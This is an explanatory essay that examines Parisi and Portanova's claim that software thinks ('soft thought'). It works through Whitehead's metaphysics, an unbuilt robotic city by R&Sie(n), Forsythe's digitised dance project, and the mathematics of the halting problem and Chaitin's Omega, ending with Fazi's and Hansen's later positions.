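# Luciana Parisi and Stamatia Portanova on "soft thought" in computation

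## What did Parisi and Portanova mean by "soft thought"?

Soft thought is a concept from the philosophy of digital media. Luciana Parisi and Stamatia Portanova (2012), in *Soft thought (in architecture and choreography)*, introduced the term for a kind of thinking that they take to belong to software itself. They hold that a running program does more than help people think or copy how they do it. It thinks in its own way, through numbers and logical operations, and can do so without any consciousness. They came to the idea from aesthetics. Critics of digital art usually look for the value of code in the pictures, sounds or buildings that people make with it, and Parisi and Portanova asked whether code had any aesthetic value before anyone made anything with it.

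Parisi's work draws on continental philosophy and the study of computing. She taught at Goldsmiths in London from 2005 to 2019. She has been Professor of Literature at Duke since 2020, according to Duke University's *Luciana Parisi*. Portanova has worked on digital culture and philosophy as a research fellow at the University of Naples "L'Orientale", according to eipcp's *Stamatia Portanova*. She also wrote *Moving without a Body*, a book on dance and software.

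Parisi and Portanova gave a talk on soft thought at a London workshop on 21 October 2010. In the workshop announcement, *A Billion Gadget Minds*, Fuller (2010) suggested that whatever people call thinking takes place among mechanisms, habits and devices, and that intelligence may be a function of this whole ensemble rather than a private property of humans. The journal Computational Culture then launched with a special issue under the workshop's title. Parisi and Portanova's essay fits the theme but goes further than the announcement, since they hold that software can think without being part of an ensemble that includes people.

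Sources give different dates for the same essay. The file is stamped 12 October 2011, probably the day someone uploaded it to the journal's website. Monoskop's online bibliography, *Luciana Parisi*, dates the essay to November 2011, while the repository of Birkbeck, University of London, lists it under 2012. A blog notice of 14 February 2012, *Article* (2012), still describes the journal issue as new.

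### The definition

Parisi and Portanova define soft thought as the "numerical and logical mode of thinking which is proper of software itself". They leave out conscious reflection and any subject who reflects, and they don't require code to produce something. They write that numbers need not turn into colours and sounds to be treated as aesthetic objects.

Parisi and Portanova regard algorithms (finite lists of exact steps that a machine can follow) as first of all ways of processing quantities, and they locate the aesthetic value of software in that processing. If a program sorts a million numbers and then shuts down without displaying the result, they would discuss the sorting itself, while most theories of digital art would find nothing to discuss because nobody saw or heard anything.

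In Parisi and Portanova's account, numerical processing is always both physical, in the operations of the machine, and conceptual, in its grasp of numbers as possibilities. They therefore do not quite claim that software is independent of hardware, but they do deny that the machine, or a human body in front of it, gives the thinking its character. Whether they can keep the physical and conceptual sides apart in this way depends on the philosophy they borrow.

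### Whitehead's vocabulary

The philosophy comes from *Process and Reality* (1929) by Alfred North Whitehead, a mathematician who had turned to metaphysics. Whitehead thought that the world consists of events and that lasting things are patterns among them. His basic unit is the *actual entity*, an event that comes about by taking in other events. He called these units "drops of experience" and counted among them both God and "the most trivial puff of existence" in remote empty space.

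Whitehead called an entity's taking in of something a *prehension*. Every prehension has a subject (the entity that does it), a datum (what the entity takes in) and a *subjective form* (how the entity takes it in). The subjective form can include emotion and consciousness, but it doesn't have to include consciousness. Whitehead also called a prehension a *feeling* when the datum contributes something to the entity. A negative prehension excludes its datum.

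In a *physical prehension*, an entity takes in another actual entity, something that exists, while in a *conceptual prehension* it takes in a possibility, such as a colour, a number or a pattern. Whitehead calls such a possibility an *eternal object*, and it becomes part of the actual world only when some entity realises it.

Whitehead used thirst as an example. A thirsty person physically feels the present state of their body, but also feels an urge towards something that has not happened yet, the quenching of the thirst. Whitehead counted this urge as a conceptual prehension, even though the person need not put it into words. He thought that insects and plants had appetites of the same general kind.

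The example also illustrates the distinction between pure and real potential, which will be important later. Relief from thirst, considered apart from any drinker or place, is a *pure potential*, one of the ways things could be. What a particular thirsty person can do about it is a matter of *real potential*, which depends on what has already happened, such as whether there is a tap in the next room or only desert for miles. Whitehead described real potential as relative to a standpoint in a settled world. In a computer, a given pattern of zeros and ones is a pure potential whether or not any machine ever holds it. Which pattern a particular machine can hold at its next step is a matter of real potential, and depends on its program and its present contents.

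Parisi and Portanova briefly give a computational example, saying that in every addition, one addend prehends another. In 3 + 4, each number contributes to making the 7. Physically, the electrical states that represent 3 and 4 determine the next state. Conceptually, the addition involves the number seven, which the machine could also have reached from 5 and 2 and which belongs to no particular machine.

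The example conflicts with Whitehead's scheme, though. Numbers are eternal objects in both his scheme and the essay, and eternal objects do not prehend anything, because Whitehead reserved agency for actual entities. Strictly, then, the 3 cannot prehend the 4. The event in the machine during which the addition takes place could prehend both. This correction is simple, but it makes a physical event central to an account that was meant to be about code.

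### From feeling to thought

Parisi and Portanova write that physical prehensions underlie all perception and conceptual prehensions underlie all thought. Software handles numerical data that is not yet actual, and Whitehead wrote that a conceptual prehension makes no reference to particular actual things. They therefore conclude that software's calculations can "easily" count as pure conceptual feeling, and by thought they mean conceptual feeling.

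Each of these steps is open to question. The claim that software deals in possibilities seems true of what its data mean to a user, but Parisi and Portanova need it to be true of the software itself. A spreadsheet's figure for next year's sales is a possibility for the person who typed it in, but inside the machine it is a stored charge, as actual as any other. Parisi and Portanova also define conceptual feeling by combining two passages of Whitehead. The phrase "what is not and may be" comes from his discussion of appetite, in which a present physical feeling carries an urge towards something else. The rest of their quotation comes from the next page, where he describes conceptual prehension on its own. In context, the first phrase depends on a bodily feeling, which soft thought was supposed to do without.

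Whitehead only partly supports Parisi and Portanova's equation of conceptual feeling with thought. He presented prehension as a generalisation of what Descartes called thinking, and he quoted with approval Descartes's statement that feeling, in a precise sense, is nothing other than thinking. Yet he also listed thought, along with consciousness and sense-perception, among the "unessential elements in experience". He placed it in late phases of an event, where conceptual and physical prehensions have already combined, and said it might not occur at all. For Whitehead, a pure conceptual prehension is the most basic operation of mentality, but it is not yet thought. Parisi and Portanova are therefore extending his concept of thought, which is legitimate but needs a separate justification.

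Parisi and Portanova can say that code has an aesthetic side, even when it has no audience, because they use Whitehead's broad notion of feeling. The word "aesthetic" goes back to the Greek *aisthesis*, sensing or perceiving, and in that sense an aesthetic of unseen numbers would be a contradiction. On Whitehead's notion, however, an event can feel a number without sensing it, and Parisi and Portanova accordingly speak of numbers that are "conceptually felt but not directly sensed". Their moves from feeling to thought and from thought to aesthetics both depend on this broad meaning of "feeling".

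### Glitches, bodies and extended minds

Parisi and Portanova contrast soft thought with four other ideas. One, held by glitch artists and theorists, is that the value of code lies in its failures. The essay names, among others, the composer Kim Cascone, who wrote about an "aesthetics of failure", and the theorist Tony Sampson. A corrupted image or a stuttering recording contains something no programmer planned, which suggests that code can do more than carry out orders. Parisi and Portanova credit the glitch theorists with seeing that code keeps changing as processes run, and even with treating it as a mode of thought. But they object that, on this view, code matters only when it does something in the material world, if only by malfunctioning, and surprise has to come from a break in the system. They believe there is indeterminacy even inside an algorithm that runs perfectly, and they draw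 on the mathematics of incomputability (the study of problems and numbers that no algorithm can fully work out) to support this.

In *New Philosophy for New Media* (2004), Mark Hansen gives the human body the role that glitch artists give to the accident. Parisi and Portanova present him as arguing that digital technology matters to art because it lets people perceive and even imagine space and time in new ways. They mention motion capture, in which artists record a performer's movements and let the fluidity of those movements guide the design of the technology. It can seem natural to say that the art begins when somebody perceives the output, since a file has no look or sound of its own and the same bits can drive a screen or a loudspeaker. But Parisi and Portanova object that Hansen's approach turns digital art into a means of drawing out bodily sensations and overlooks the calculation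 that made those sensations possible.

The philosopher Andy Clark's view is much closer to Parisi and Portanova's. He argues that the mind can extend into tools, so that a notebook or a computer may form part of somebody's thinking. If a notebook does the job that memory does for other people, it is hard to say why it should matter so much that the notebook is outside the skull. Parisi and Portanova agree with him that thought does not stop at the skin. They disagree with him over what they call the syntax model, the view that thought is a fixed grammar that can run on any suitable body, organic or not. On that model, a computer can only run the kind of thought that humans already have, and they ask how a new kind could ever appear.

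It is a good question, but Parisi and Portanova describe Clark's position only roughly. They take their account of his "extended functionalism" largely from Michael Wheeler, another speaker at the 2010 workshop. They say it rests on both syntax and connectionism, although connectionists, who model the mind as a network of simple units, have usually opposed people who think in terms of syntax. They also charge Clark with placing the mind before the body and, within a few lines, with making thought depend on a material ground. A functionalist could accept both descriptions, because thought could need some material but no particular one. Parisi and Portanova say something similar about software.

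At the other extreme, Francisco Varela and Evan Thompson developed *enactivism* in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), written with Eleanor Rosch. Enactivism is the theory that a living being's cognition arises from its recurrent patterns of perceiving and acting in its surroundings, not from an inner picture of the world that it builds before acting. On this view, a program that manipulates symbols has no such history of action. Parisi and Portanova reply that Varela and Thompson assume only living organisms can think. They add that critics of computation have been too quick to conclude that information processing cannot cope with contingencies, such as the odd events that disrupt a computer's control of city traffic.

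This last reply is the weakest of the four. Enactivists tie thinking to life because an organism has to keep itself going and so has a stake in what happens to it. Parisi and Portanova reject the link without addressing this reason. Better traffic software would not settle the matter, because enactivists doubt whether the software has a world at all.

Parisi and Portanova object more generally that under both Clark's theory and enactivism, despite their differences, code would have aesthetic value only when it acts on a material body. This criticism fairly describes a gap in the literature, and it also applies to Hansen and the glitch theorists. But one can accept that nobody had looked at calculation for its own sake and still doubt that it involves any thought or feeling.

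### Could a stone think?

Parisi and Portanova's case for finding thought in software is largely a matter of definition, as they indicate when they connect the value of software with "something that we define as 'thought'". There is nothing wrong with that in itself, since philosophers often give an old word a new and exact use. Their argument is conditional. If one accepts Whitehead's account of conceptual prehension, agrees to call conceptual prehension thought, and grants that programs prehend numbers, then programs think. Someone who doesn't accept all three premises has no reason yet to accept the conclusion.

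Even a reader who grants all three can object that the definition seems to include almost everything. Parisi and Portanova mention a stone that prehends the water it falls into. They also repeat Whitehead's claim that every actual entity has a mental side as well as a physical one, "no matter how small and how inorganic" it is. If having a mental side is enough for thinking, then stones think too, and it is unclear what we learn about software by saying that it thinks.

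A follower of Whitehead could answer that a stone is what he called a society, a crowd of events that pass a common form from one to the next, rather than an actual entity. He looked for unified experience in animals with some central control, which a stone lacks. Each event has a mental side, but Whitehead judged it negligible in inorganic things, as far as anyone can observe. Such things receive, store and return what comes to them "without loss or gain". He associated thinking with the higher organisms, which meet new circumstances with new possibilities of their own, while lower organisms get by on "thoughtless adjustment".

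The answer works for the stone but raises a problem for the computer. A processor is also an inorganic society, and receiving, storing and giving back without loss or gain is almost exactly what computer memory is designed to do. By this standard, a running program would have to add something that its instructions and inputs had not already determined, and engineers work hard to ensure that ordinary programs don't.

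Parisi and Portanova could accept the wide reading, on which everything thinks a little, but soft thought would then no longer be "proper" to software, since even sand would have some. They could instead use the words "numerical and logical" to distinguish software from a stone, on the grounds that software takes in numbers. But a falling stone also realises a numerical pattern, since the distance it covers grows with the square of the time, so they would have to explain why the program takes in its numbers *as* numbers while the stone merely conforms to them.

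Both ways out have significant drawbacks. To treat soft thought as special to software while keeping Whitehead, Parisi and Portanova need evidence that an algorithm can be original, in the sense of going beyond what it inherits. They look for this evidence in a computed city and a digitised dance, and in the quantities behind both that no algorithm can compute.

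## What do a computed city and a digitised dance show about it?

The computed city is *I've heard about…*, which the French architects R&Sie(n) showed at the Musée d'Art Moderne de la Ville de Paris from July to October 2005. Parisi and Portanova, who call it *I've heard about it*, describe it as the computation of an urban space that does not yet exist. They say its algorithms make the city grow beyond its initial conditions. If they are right, the program adds something of its own, as their argument requires.

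### The city and its machine

R&Sie(n) wrote the project as the rulebook of a place where people already live. *I've heard about…*, by the practice's research organisation New-Territories, sets out numbered rules that cover everything from how the structure grows to what residents must demolish when they move out. A construction robot called the Viab (from "variability" and "viability") travels along the structure and extends it by secreting concrete.

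The growth script takes in three kinds of data. The first describes the site: the existing buildings, the natural light, the structural limits and the size of the living cells. The second comes from the inhabitants' bodies. People inhale tiny receptors that last 24 hours, react to a stress hormone and release formaldehyde. A laser instrument detects the formaldehyde, which gives the Viabs a reading of the neighbourhood's stress. The third comes through an electronic network, which residents use to ask for more space or propose changes to the rules. A proposal lapses if more than a third of citizens don't respond, and it needs a majority among people who live next to one another.

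When someone requests growth somewhere in the structure, a signal spreads from that place and strengthens over time. The Viab follows these signals while it inspects the structure for weaknesses. It builds more readily on parts that bulge outwards, where there is more light. A feed line connects the Viab to a source of raw material, and at each step the Viab extends this line, draws back along it or builds a new link. When no signal attracts it, it picks a direction at random.

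New-Territories work out what this would produce in a simplified case, where every extension goes upwards and extending is as likely as drawing back. Most of the moves cancel out, so after *n* steps the structure is about √*n* high. The sideways moves partly cancel too, so it is about the fourth root of *n* wide in each direction. After 10,000 steps it would be roughly 100 units high and 10 by 10 across, a volume of 10,000, so the Viab would have filled a fair share of the space it moved through. The stress readings then distort the pattern and cause abnormal branches or dense patches. The architects could predict the structure's rough proportions, though nobody could predict its exact shape.

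The project's own documents suggest that the city was a proposal, although Parisi and Portanova write that the urban space is "in fact actually constructed" by the Viab. In the catalogue of the Paris show, Roche, Lavaux and colleagues credit two makers of prototypes, along with a mathematician, a science-fiction writer and a specialist in hypnosis, and the curators call the work an "urban speculation". The version listed on the art collection TBA21's page for *I've heard about…* consists of a 3D-printed model about 80 centimetres at its longest and a video of three and a half minutes. The architects based the Viab on contour crafting, a method of large-scale concrete printing invented by the engineer Behrokh Khoshnevis. In his note for the project, he wrote about what such a robot could do if it were fitted with his nozzles.

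In *Machinisme*, Roche describes the development of a later machine, the Viab02, which uses compressed air and extrudes a mixture of bioplastic and cement. Parisi and Portanova's account of the Viab closely matches Roche's and shares the phrase "robotic muscle system", but they also give their Viab the chemical sensors of the 2005 city. They seem to have combined a robot with abilities that it had only in the rulebook.

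### Guattari's metamodel

Parisi and Portanova can answer that an unbuilt city suits their argument, since they locate soft thought in the calculation. They call the project a *metamodel*, a term they take from the French psychoanalyst and philosopher Félix Guattari. An ordinary model represents something that exists or is a blueprint for something that people will build, whereas a metamodel constructs its own points of reference as it goes. Guattari regarded such formal constructions as no less real than physical things.

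Guattari's main example came from physics. As Parisi and Portanova explain it, physicists arrive at virtual particles through mathematics and know them only by their effects. Because the mathematics came before the physical entity, Guattari concluded that nature does not come before the signs people use to describe it. Parisi and Portanova think the city's algorithms work in the same way, because they refer to no existing town and make "a city in themselves".

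The example supports less than that. Mathematics can describe something before anyone observes it, as when physicists posited the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012. They spent those decades looking because the equations alone did not settle whether the particle existed, and they have posited others that nobody has found. Designs for unbuilt houses also refer to things that don't exist yet, and we don't usually take that as evidence that the drawings think.

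Parisi and Portanova rely on the machine to get from a metamodel to thinking. In their view, the way the Viab gathers data, orders them and lays down material is already its thinking, so that machines do not have thought but "are" thought. They reject extended-mind theory, on which the Viab would host a thought that could equally run on another device. They cite Whitehead's remark that in algebra "the manipulation of the algebraical symbols does your reasoning for you". Anyone who has solved an equation by moving terms around will recognise the experience, but Whitehead's "your" refers to a person who has chosen the problem and will read the answer, and the symbols save that person work.

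Parisi and Portanova's more important claim is that the Viab's instructions change according to how the machine orders its data. They write of algorithms "continuously re-programmed through their own coral-like growth". In New-Territories' design, the script's parameters change all the time and the stress readings can disturb how it runs, but only an electronic proposal from the citizens can change the code. If anyone reprograms the Viab in another way, it stops building. The architects also define an algorithm as a set of rules whose application is "mechanical (i.e. unthinking)". Parisi and Portanova needn't accept that definition, but it is hard for them to cite the Viab as a machine that rewrites itself when its designers gave that power to the residents.

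The city's unpredictability therefore comes from its inhabitants and from random choices. Parisi and Portanova themselves say that chance entering a formal system from outside could never be enough to explain soft thought.

### From a dance to a set of objects

Their second case is a project that people actually carried out. In 2000 the choreographer William Forsythe created *One Flat Thing, reproduced*, a dance in which performers rush about among 20 tables. He then turned it into a website, Synchronous Objects, with Maria Palazzi and Norah Zuniga Shaw of Ohio State University. According to its home page, more than 30 researchers contributed to the site, which opened in 2009 with 20 "objects": animations, graphics and interactive tools. The interactive version stopped working at the end of 2021 because it depended on Flash, which was no longer available.

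Forsythe and Zuniga Shaw (2009), in *The Dance The Data The Objects*, explain the dance's structure. Its 17 dancers perform and recombine 25 main themes, and give one another more than 200 cues for timing. Their actions also form *alignments*, brief moments when they share an attribute such as shape, direction or timing. One dancer's arm may swing as another's leg does. About 200 of the thousands of alignments are "sync-ups", in which a dancer's task is to join with someone else for a moment.

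The team worked from a film of 15 and a half minutes. Animators followed a single point on each dancer in front and top views, then combined the two to get the dancer's position in three dimensions at every moment. The rest of the data came from the dancers, who told the team when they gave or received a cue, which theme they were performing and which sync-ups they were aware of. The team resolved any differences between the dancers' accounts.

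The data included the sync-ups but not most of the alignments. Forsythe and Zuniga Shaw write that the team did not quantify the whole system of alignments, because it rested more on observation and "Forsythe's choreographic eye" than on the dancers' accounts. The team instead drew these alignments over the film, in an object called Alignment Annotations. Blades (2015), in *Affective Traces in Virtual Spaces*, describes coloured lines and curves that appear on the film only while two movements correspond. If viewers switch the film off, the lines spiral and cross on a black background.

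This object probably appealed to Parisi and Portanova because it preserves a structure of the dance without the dancers, and that structure may be easier to see than it was on stage. They suggest that order is itself an aesthetic aspect of the dance, one that audiences often miss in live performance. They say little about how the lines got there. Alignment Annotations is their main example of a mathematical idea at work in software, but it is also the object in the project that most clearly depended on a person looking at a film.

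### Grids, tools and counterpoint

Parisi and Portanova discuss two other ways to understand the project, and find both too narrow. The first draws on the geographer Nigel Thrift, who used the word *qualculation* for the constant background calculation that now surrounds people and changes how they perceive space and time. For example, two friends with phones don't need to fix a meeting place in advance, because they can adjust as they go, and after a while appointments feel less fixed. On this reading, the grid of measurements that the Ohio team laid over the dance gives people new ways to perceive and navigate it. Parisi and Portanova accept that this happens, but object that Thrift makes novelty an effect of repeated calculation, with each state leading to the next. In Whitehead's terms, he accounts for real potential, which is what past events make possible, but leaves out pure potential.

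The other comes from Alva Noe, a philosopher who took part in the project. In *Alva Noe on dance, knowledge, and sync objects*, he compares the website to a weather bureau's model of a storm. The dance is nearly impossible to take in as a whole, and the model is a tool for thinking about it. He adds that a useful model must have something like the complexity of what it models, so people can get lost in it, as they can in a map. They may then start to study the model for its own sake, as mathematicians do when they devise a formal system to see what follows from it and end up asking whether the system is consistent.

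Parisi and Portanova like this last point, which reminds them of Guattari, but they find the idea of a tool restrictive. I think Noe's account is stronger than they allow, because it explains how something people made for a purpose can surprise them and raise new questions without doing any thinking.

Parisi and Portanova's own explanation starts from counterpoint, which Forsythe defines for this dance in terms of an "intermittent and irregular coincidence of attributes" that produces an ordered interplay. They treat counterpoint as an eternal object, an idea of accord that dancers, musicians or programs could realise in endless ways. They follow the critic Steven Shaviro's reading of Whitehead, in which something new appears when an event selects an idea and so gives its inherited data a new, definite form. For example, the film already contains an arm and a leg that swing together. Selecting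 counterpoint makes the two swings an alignment with its own shape and duration, without adding any data.

This describes what happened in Ohio well, but it is hard to say who or what did the selecting. Forsythe had composed the dance by counterpoint years before anyone digitised it, and the team then spent three years working with him and his dancers to find and name its parts. Parisi and Portanova write that it is "not so important" whether the selection is material, organic, human or atomic. The distinction may not matter for a general theory of novelty, but it matters a great deal for the claim that software thinks, because if the selection was human, the case is an example of people thinking with the help of software.

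### Who did the designing?

In both projects, people chose what to measure, which categories to use and how the rules would process the results. An essay in the catalogue by Roche and colleagues describes the Viab as "our own concepts objectified in a technological form", which is nearly the opposite of a thought that belongs to the machine.

Human design does not refute soft thought, however. Pocket calculators calculate even though people designed them, and children think even though they get most of their categories from parents and teachers. Parisi and Portanova could say that soft thought concerns what a program does while it runs, whoever wrote it. That is reasonable, but then the two cases can only illustrate the definition. To be evidence for soft thought, they would need to contain a distinction or pattern that the program introduced and that one could not trace to the designers'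 categories, the users' input or a random choice.

A few details come closer to showing soft thought than the ones Parisi and Portanova emphasise. New-Territories expect the Viab to produce cysts, cankers and other malformations that no one asked for, and it repairs only those that threaten the structure's stability. These shapes would be new, but wind and water also carve new shapes into cliffs, so novelty alone isn't evidence of thought. In the dance project, Synchronous Objects' *Image Gallery* includes Difference Forms, which uses video processing of the view from above to bring out fleeting alignments. The software helps find these alignments, but people chose the processing and see the alignments in the result, and nothing suggests that the program treated them as alignments.

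Portanova (2013) returned to dance in her own book, *Moving without a Body*. She asks what happens to movement when technology turns it into numerical code, and argues that the question calls for philosophy rather than a technical assessment of how well software records motion. One chapter considers whether digital objects can change or be processes. The *Review Of "Moving Without A Body" By S. Portanova* describes a history of audiovisual tools, choreographic examples and the philosophical concepts that Portanova aligns with them, and quotes her aim of offering a "speculative proposition" for a philosophy of movement. This project is wider than the essay's. A persuasive account of movement as code would help explain why a dance can survive without its dancers, but it would not show that the software, rather than Forsythe, supplied the idea of counterpoint. To answer the objection for dance,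 Portanova would need a way to distinguish the software's contribution from Forsythe's, and aligning examples with concepts does not provide one.

Oliveira's (2015) doctoral thesis on such digital projects, *Choreographic Objects*, takes a position between the two. He also works from process philosophy and agrees that computing choreographic ideas involves things no algorithm can compute. But he looks for novelty in the encounter between dancing bodies and digital machines. His view fits how the Ohio team worked, with interviews, arguments over terms and hand-drawn lines, because he gives up the idea that the thinking belongs to the software itself.

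## Does the mathematics of incomputability support the claim that algorithms think?

In the city and the dance, anything new could have come from the designers, the users or a random choice. Parisi and Portanova also make a case that doesn't depend on these examples. They argue that every algorithm, even one that runs perfectly, involves quantities that no algorithm can compute, and that thought and novelty enter software through these quantities. They take the mathematics from Alan Turing and especially Gregory Chaitin.

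### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. Running a program until it stops shows that it finishes, but a program still running after a year might stop the next day or never. There is a short proof that no general test can determine in advance, for every program and input, whether the program will finish.

Suppose somebody had written a test that could tell whether any program halts on a given input. They could use it to build a program *q*, which takes the text of any program *p* and tests whether *p* would halt when given its own text. If the answer is yes, *q* loops forever. If the answer is no, *q* halts. When *q* is run on its own text, it does the opposite of what the test predicts, so no test can be right about every program.

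Turing's 1936 paper is usually credited with proving that the halting problem is undecidable, but Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that it never mentions halting. Turing wanted his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He proved, among other things, that no method can decide whether a given machine will ever print a given symbol, a problem equivalent to the halting problem. Stephen Kleene published the familiar self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

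The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but many individual programs are easy to decide. Chaitin (2006), in *The Halting Probability Omega*, adds that the difficulty disappears once there is a time limit. To find out whether a program will print a certain digit within a trillion years, one could in principle run it for that long and check.

### Omega

Chaitin turned the halting problem into a number. Chaitin, in *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics*, imagines feeding a computer a program chosen by coin tosses, with a new toss each time the computer asks for another bit. Omega is the probability that the computer eventually halts. The definition requires that no valid program be the beginning of another, so that the computer can tell when it has read a whole program. A program *p* that is |*p*| bits long then comes up with probability 2^(−|*p*|), and Omega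 adds up these probabilities for the programs that halt:

Ω = Σ 2^(−|*p*|), over all programs *p* that halt.

A toy machine might have only four programs: 0, 10, 110 and 111. None is the beginning of another. If all of them halt except 110, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.875.

Someone who knew this total could work out which programs halt. They would start all four programs and add each one's share when it stopped. Once 0, 10 and 111 had stopped, the shares would add up to 0.875. If 110 stopped too, the sum would rise to 1, which is more than the known total, so they could be certain that 110 never halts.

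The toy sum is computable, since a one-line program can print 0.875. Incomputability arises only with a universal machine, a general-purpose computer that can run every algorithm. Anyone who had the first *N* bits of Omega for such a machine could work out which programs up to *N* bits long halt, by the same method of running programs and adding up shares. An algorithm that could list all the digits of Omega would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. A computer can produce better and better estimates from below, but there is no general way to know how close they are. The digits are also incompressible. Chaitin shows that a program that prints the first *N* bits must be roughly *N* bits long.

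Parisi and Portanova mistakenly describe Omega as "a discrete infinity of real numbers, as Gregory Chaitin defines it". In *Meta Math!*, the book they cite, Chaitin calls it "a specific well-determined real number". Its value depends on the choice of machine, but each machine has only one Omega, with infinitely many binary digits. Parisi and Portanova may have been thinking of these digits, since they also write of incomputable series of 0s and 1s. The mistake matters because it makes Omega sound like a supply of data that algorithms might come across, rather than a single number that summarises which programs halt.

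### From a limit to a thought

Parisi and Portanova start from the existence of incomputable quantities. They say that this limit on computation is "the very condition by which algorithmic finite rules can be established". From this they infer that algorithms, as they run, conceptually prehend incomputable data, which means taking them in as possibilities. They identify this prehension with thought and treat it as a source of novelty, because the rules can never exhaust the data. They call it "contemplation", a word borrowed from Deleuze, and say that it allows the calculation to happen rather than interrupting it.

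Incomputable quantities provably exist. The claim that incomputability is a condition of computation is vague, but it has a good interpretation. Any programming language that can express every calculation that finishes can also express programs that run for ever. A general-purpose computer therefore has to allow endless programs, and in that sense the limit is a condition of having such computers.

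But this is a fact about a whole language, and Parisi and Portanova need a fact about each running program. English grammar allows more sentences than anyone could say, but it would be odd to conclude that a person who says "good morning" has taken in all the others.

A simple addition program shows the gap. It reads 3 and 4, adds them, prints 7 and halts. No digit of Omega appears in its input, working or output, and we can prove in advance that it will halt. Omega does not affect the program from outside either. If an engineer changed the toy machine so that 110 halted, the machine's total would rise from 0.875 to 1, but program 0 would run exactly as before. The dependence runs the other way, because Omega is a sum over halting programs and the adding program is one of them. So it is hard to see what Parisi and Portanova mean when they call Omega "implicit in every computational process".

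Their best reply is that this test doesn't address their claim, which is about pure potential, meaning possibility considered apart from any particular situation. They never said that Omega's digits were in the computer's memory. In Whitehead's philosophy, an event can be related to a possibility that it doesn't realise. A program that adds 3 and 4 might then have some relation to Omega even though it never uses any of its digits.

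The reply is coherent, but it makes the theorems much less important to the argument. Whitehead's metaphysics now links the program to the possibility, and it would link a program to a computable number in the same way. Parisi and Portanova's own list of eternal objects includes "two-ness" as well as Omega. If prehending an eternal object is enough for thought, the adding program already thinks when it prehends seven, and incomputability adds nothing. Otherwise, they need to explain why prehending an incomputable number would be different.

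The theorems do support a more modest conclusion, that a process can follow fixed rules and still be unforeseeable. Critics of computing often assume otherwise. Hamkins and Nenu describe a program that searches for twin primes (primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13) and prints a digit for each new pair. If the pairs ever ran out, the program would go on testing larger and larger numbers, never repeating itself and never printing again. Nobody could tell from its behaviour at any given moment that this had happened. Its rules are short and fixed, but knowing what it will do in the long run requires a proof about prime numbers.

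Still, a result can be hard to foresee without being original. Chaitin concludes in *Meta Math!* that "No mechanical process (rules of the game) can be really creative", because whatever comes out was in some sense already in the starting point. He admits that this is greatly oversimplified, and it seems too strict, since it would mean that no mathematician who deduced a theorem from known axioms was creative. But Chaitin looks for new mathematics in inspiration, imagination and experiment, while Parisi and Portanova use his number to argue that novelty arises within the rules.

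### Three meanings of "indeterminate"

The argument is appealing partly because Parisi and Portanova use the word "indeterminate" for several different things. They call counterpoint, the idea of accord that they found in Forsythe's dance, "a pure indeterminate, such as Omega itself". Counterpoint is indeterminate because people can realise it in many ways, with arms, voices or lines on a screen. The number two is indeterminate in the same sense, because a pair of shoes and a pair of planets both realise it.

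Omega is indeterminate in a different way, if at all. Each of its digits has a definite value, 0 or 1, but no algorithm can list them all. Counterpoint can't be called incomputable until somebody turns it into a number or a precise question, and the result may then be easy to compute. For example, a program could check whether two dancers' arms are moving in the same direction.

Parisi and Portanova also equate the incomputable with "random (non-compressible) data", but an incomputable number can be highly compressible. Chaitin considers a number whose first digit records whether the first program halts, whose second digit records whether the second halts, and so on. No algorithm can list all these digits, but the first 1,000 can be recovered from a count of how many of the first 1,000 programs halt, which fits into ten bits. If we run those programs until that many have halted, we know that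 the rest never will.

Incompressible data need not be incomputable either. The results of 1,000 coin tosses will almost certainly be incompressible, or very nearly so, but a program that contains them can print them. The same is true of any finite file, however random it looks. So when Parisi and Portanova write that the code of the computed city hosts "an incomputable amount of junk data", they are describing something that no actual computer could hold.

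Parisi and Portanova use "incomplete" just as loosely. They take the city whose rules R&Sie(n) left open for residents to amend as an example of the incompleteness of formal systems. But rules that people can amend are incomplete in the everyday sense of being unfinished. The mathematical sense comes from Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved, whether or not anyone can amend the axioms.

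These distinctions matter for the claim about novelty because an idea that can be realised in many ways leaves a choice that someone or something has to make. The existence of an incomputable number neither determines that choice nor shows that the software made it.

### Fazi's contingent computation

M. Beatrice Fazi, a philosopher at the University of Sussex who has written with Parisi, developed a more careful version of the idea in her book *Contingent Computation* (2018). She argues that computation can produce something new because of the limits of its formal structure. She disagrees with people who hope that calculation could in principle account for everything, an ambition she traces to Leibniz, and with critics who think that programmed machines can only repeat what people put into them.

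According to Díaz Alva (2023) in *Technics and Contingency*, Fazi prefers Turing to Gödel as a guide. Gödel trusted human intuition to grasp truths that a formal system misses, whereas Turing found the limit in mechanical procedure itself, without appealing to a mathematician's insight. Fazi concludes that computation consists of "quantities that cannot be fully counted", since one can always add another axiom to a system or another step to a calculation. She gives this inexhaustible infinity the role of Whitehead's eternal objects, the pure potential that each computation must settle into something definite.

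Parisi and Portanova write of random data that infect the code, but Fazi (2024), in *Machines That Create*, distinguishes her idea of contingency from randomness, unpredictability, chance and error. On her account, a program can be contingent without doing anything strange. She describes novelty in computation as a process that "does nothing else than what it was supposed to do" and brings itself into being by doing so.

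The adding program is therefore less of a problem for Fazi, because she never claimed that its result was surprising. But her notion of novelty is so wide that a calculator produces something new every time it works out 3 + 4. Most people who deny that computers can create anything new would still accept that each calculation is a new event.

The mathematics is also less general than Fazi needs. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete, and that an algorithm can decide every question in it. Gödel's limits apply to richer systems. If contingency comes from incompleteness, it is hard to see how all computation could be contingent, even adding two numbers. Fazi could reply that every program runs on a machine capable of more, but then the limit again applies to the whole range of programs the machine can run rather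 than to the one it is running.

### Hansen, Cavia and the physical side

Mark Hansen, whose earlier emphasis on the body Parisi and Portanova had criticised, uses Whitehead's philosophy to object to Fazi. In *The Contingency of Process, or Why There Is No Computation-in-itself* (2024), he starts from Whitehead's principle that every actual entity has both a physical and a mental pole, and so denies that any prehension can be purely conceptual. He also holds that pure potential always comes within real potential, the possibilities that past events leave open in a given situation.

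For Hansen, contingency results when an event makes something undecided definite, so a set of axioms can't be contingent before anyone computes with it. A computation is an event that involves the input, the hardware and the electricity as well as the formal rules. He thinks it is legitimate and useful for Fazi to abstract one aspect of this event, but that she then treats the abstraction as if it could act by itself.

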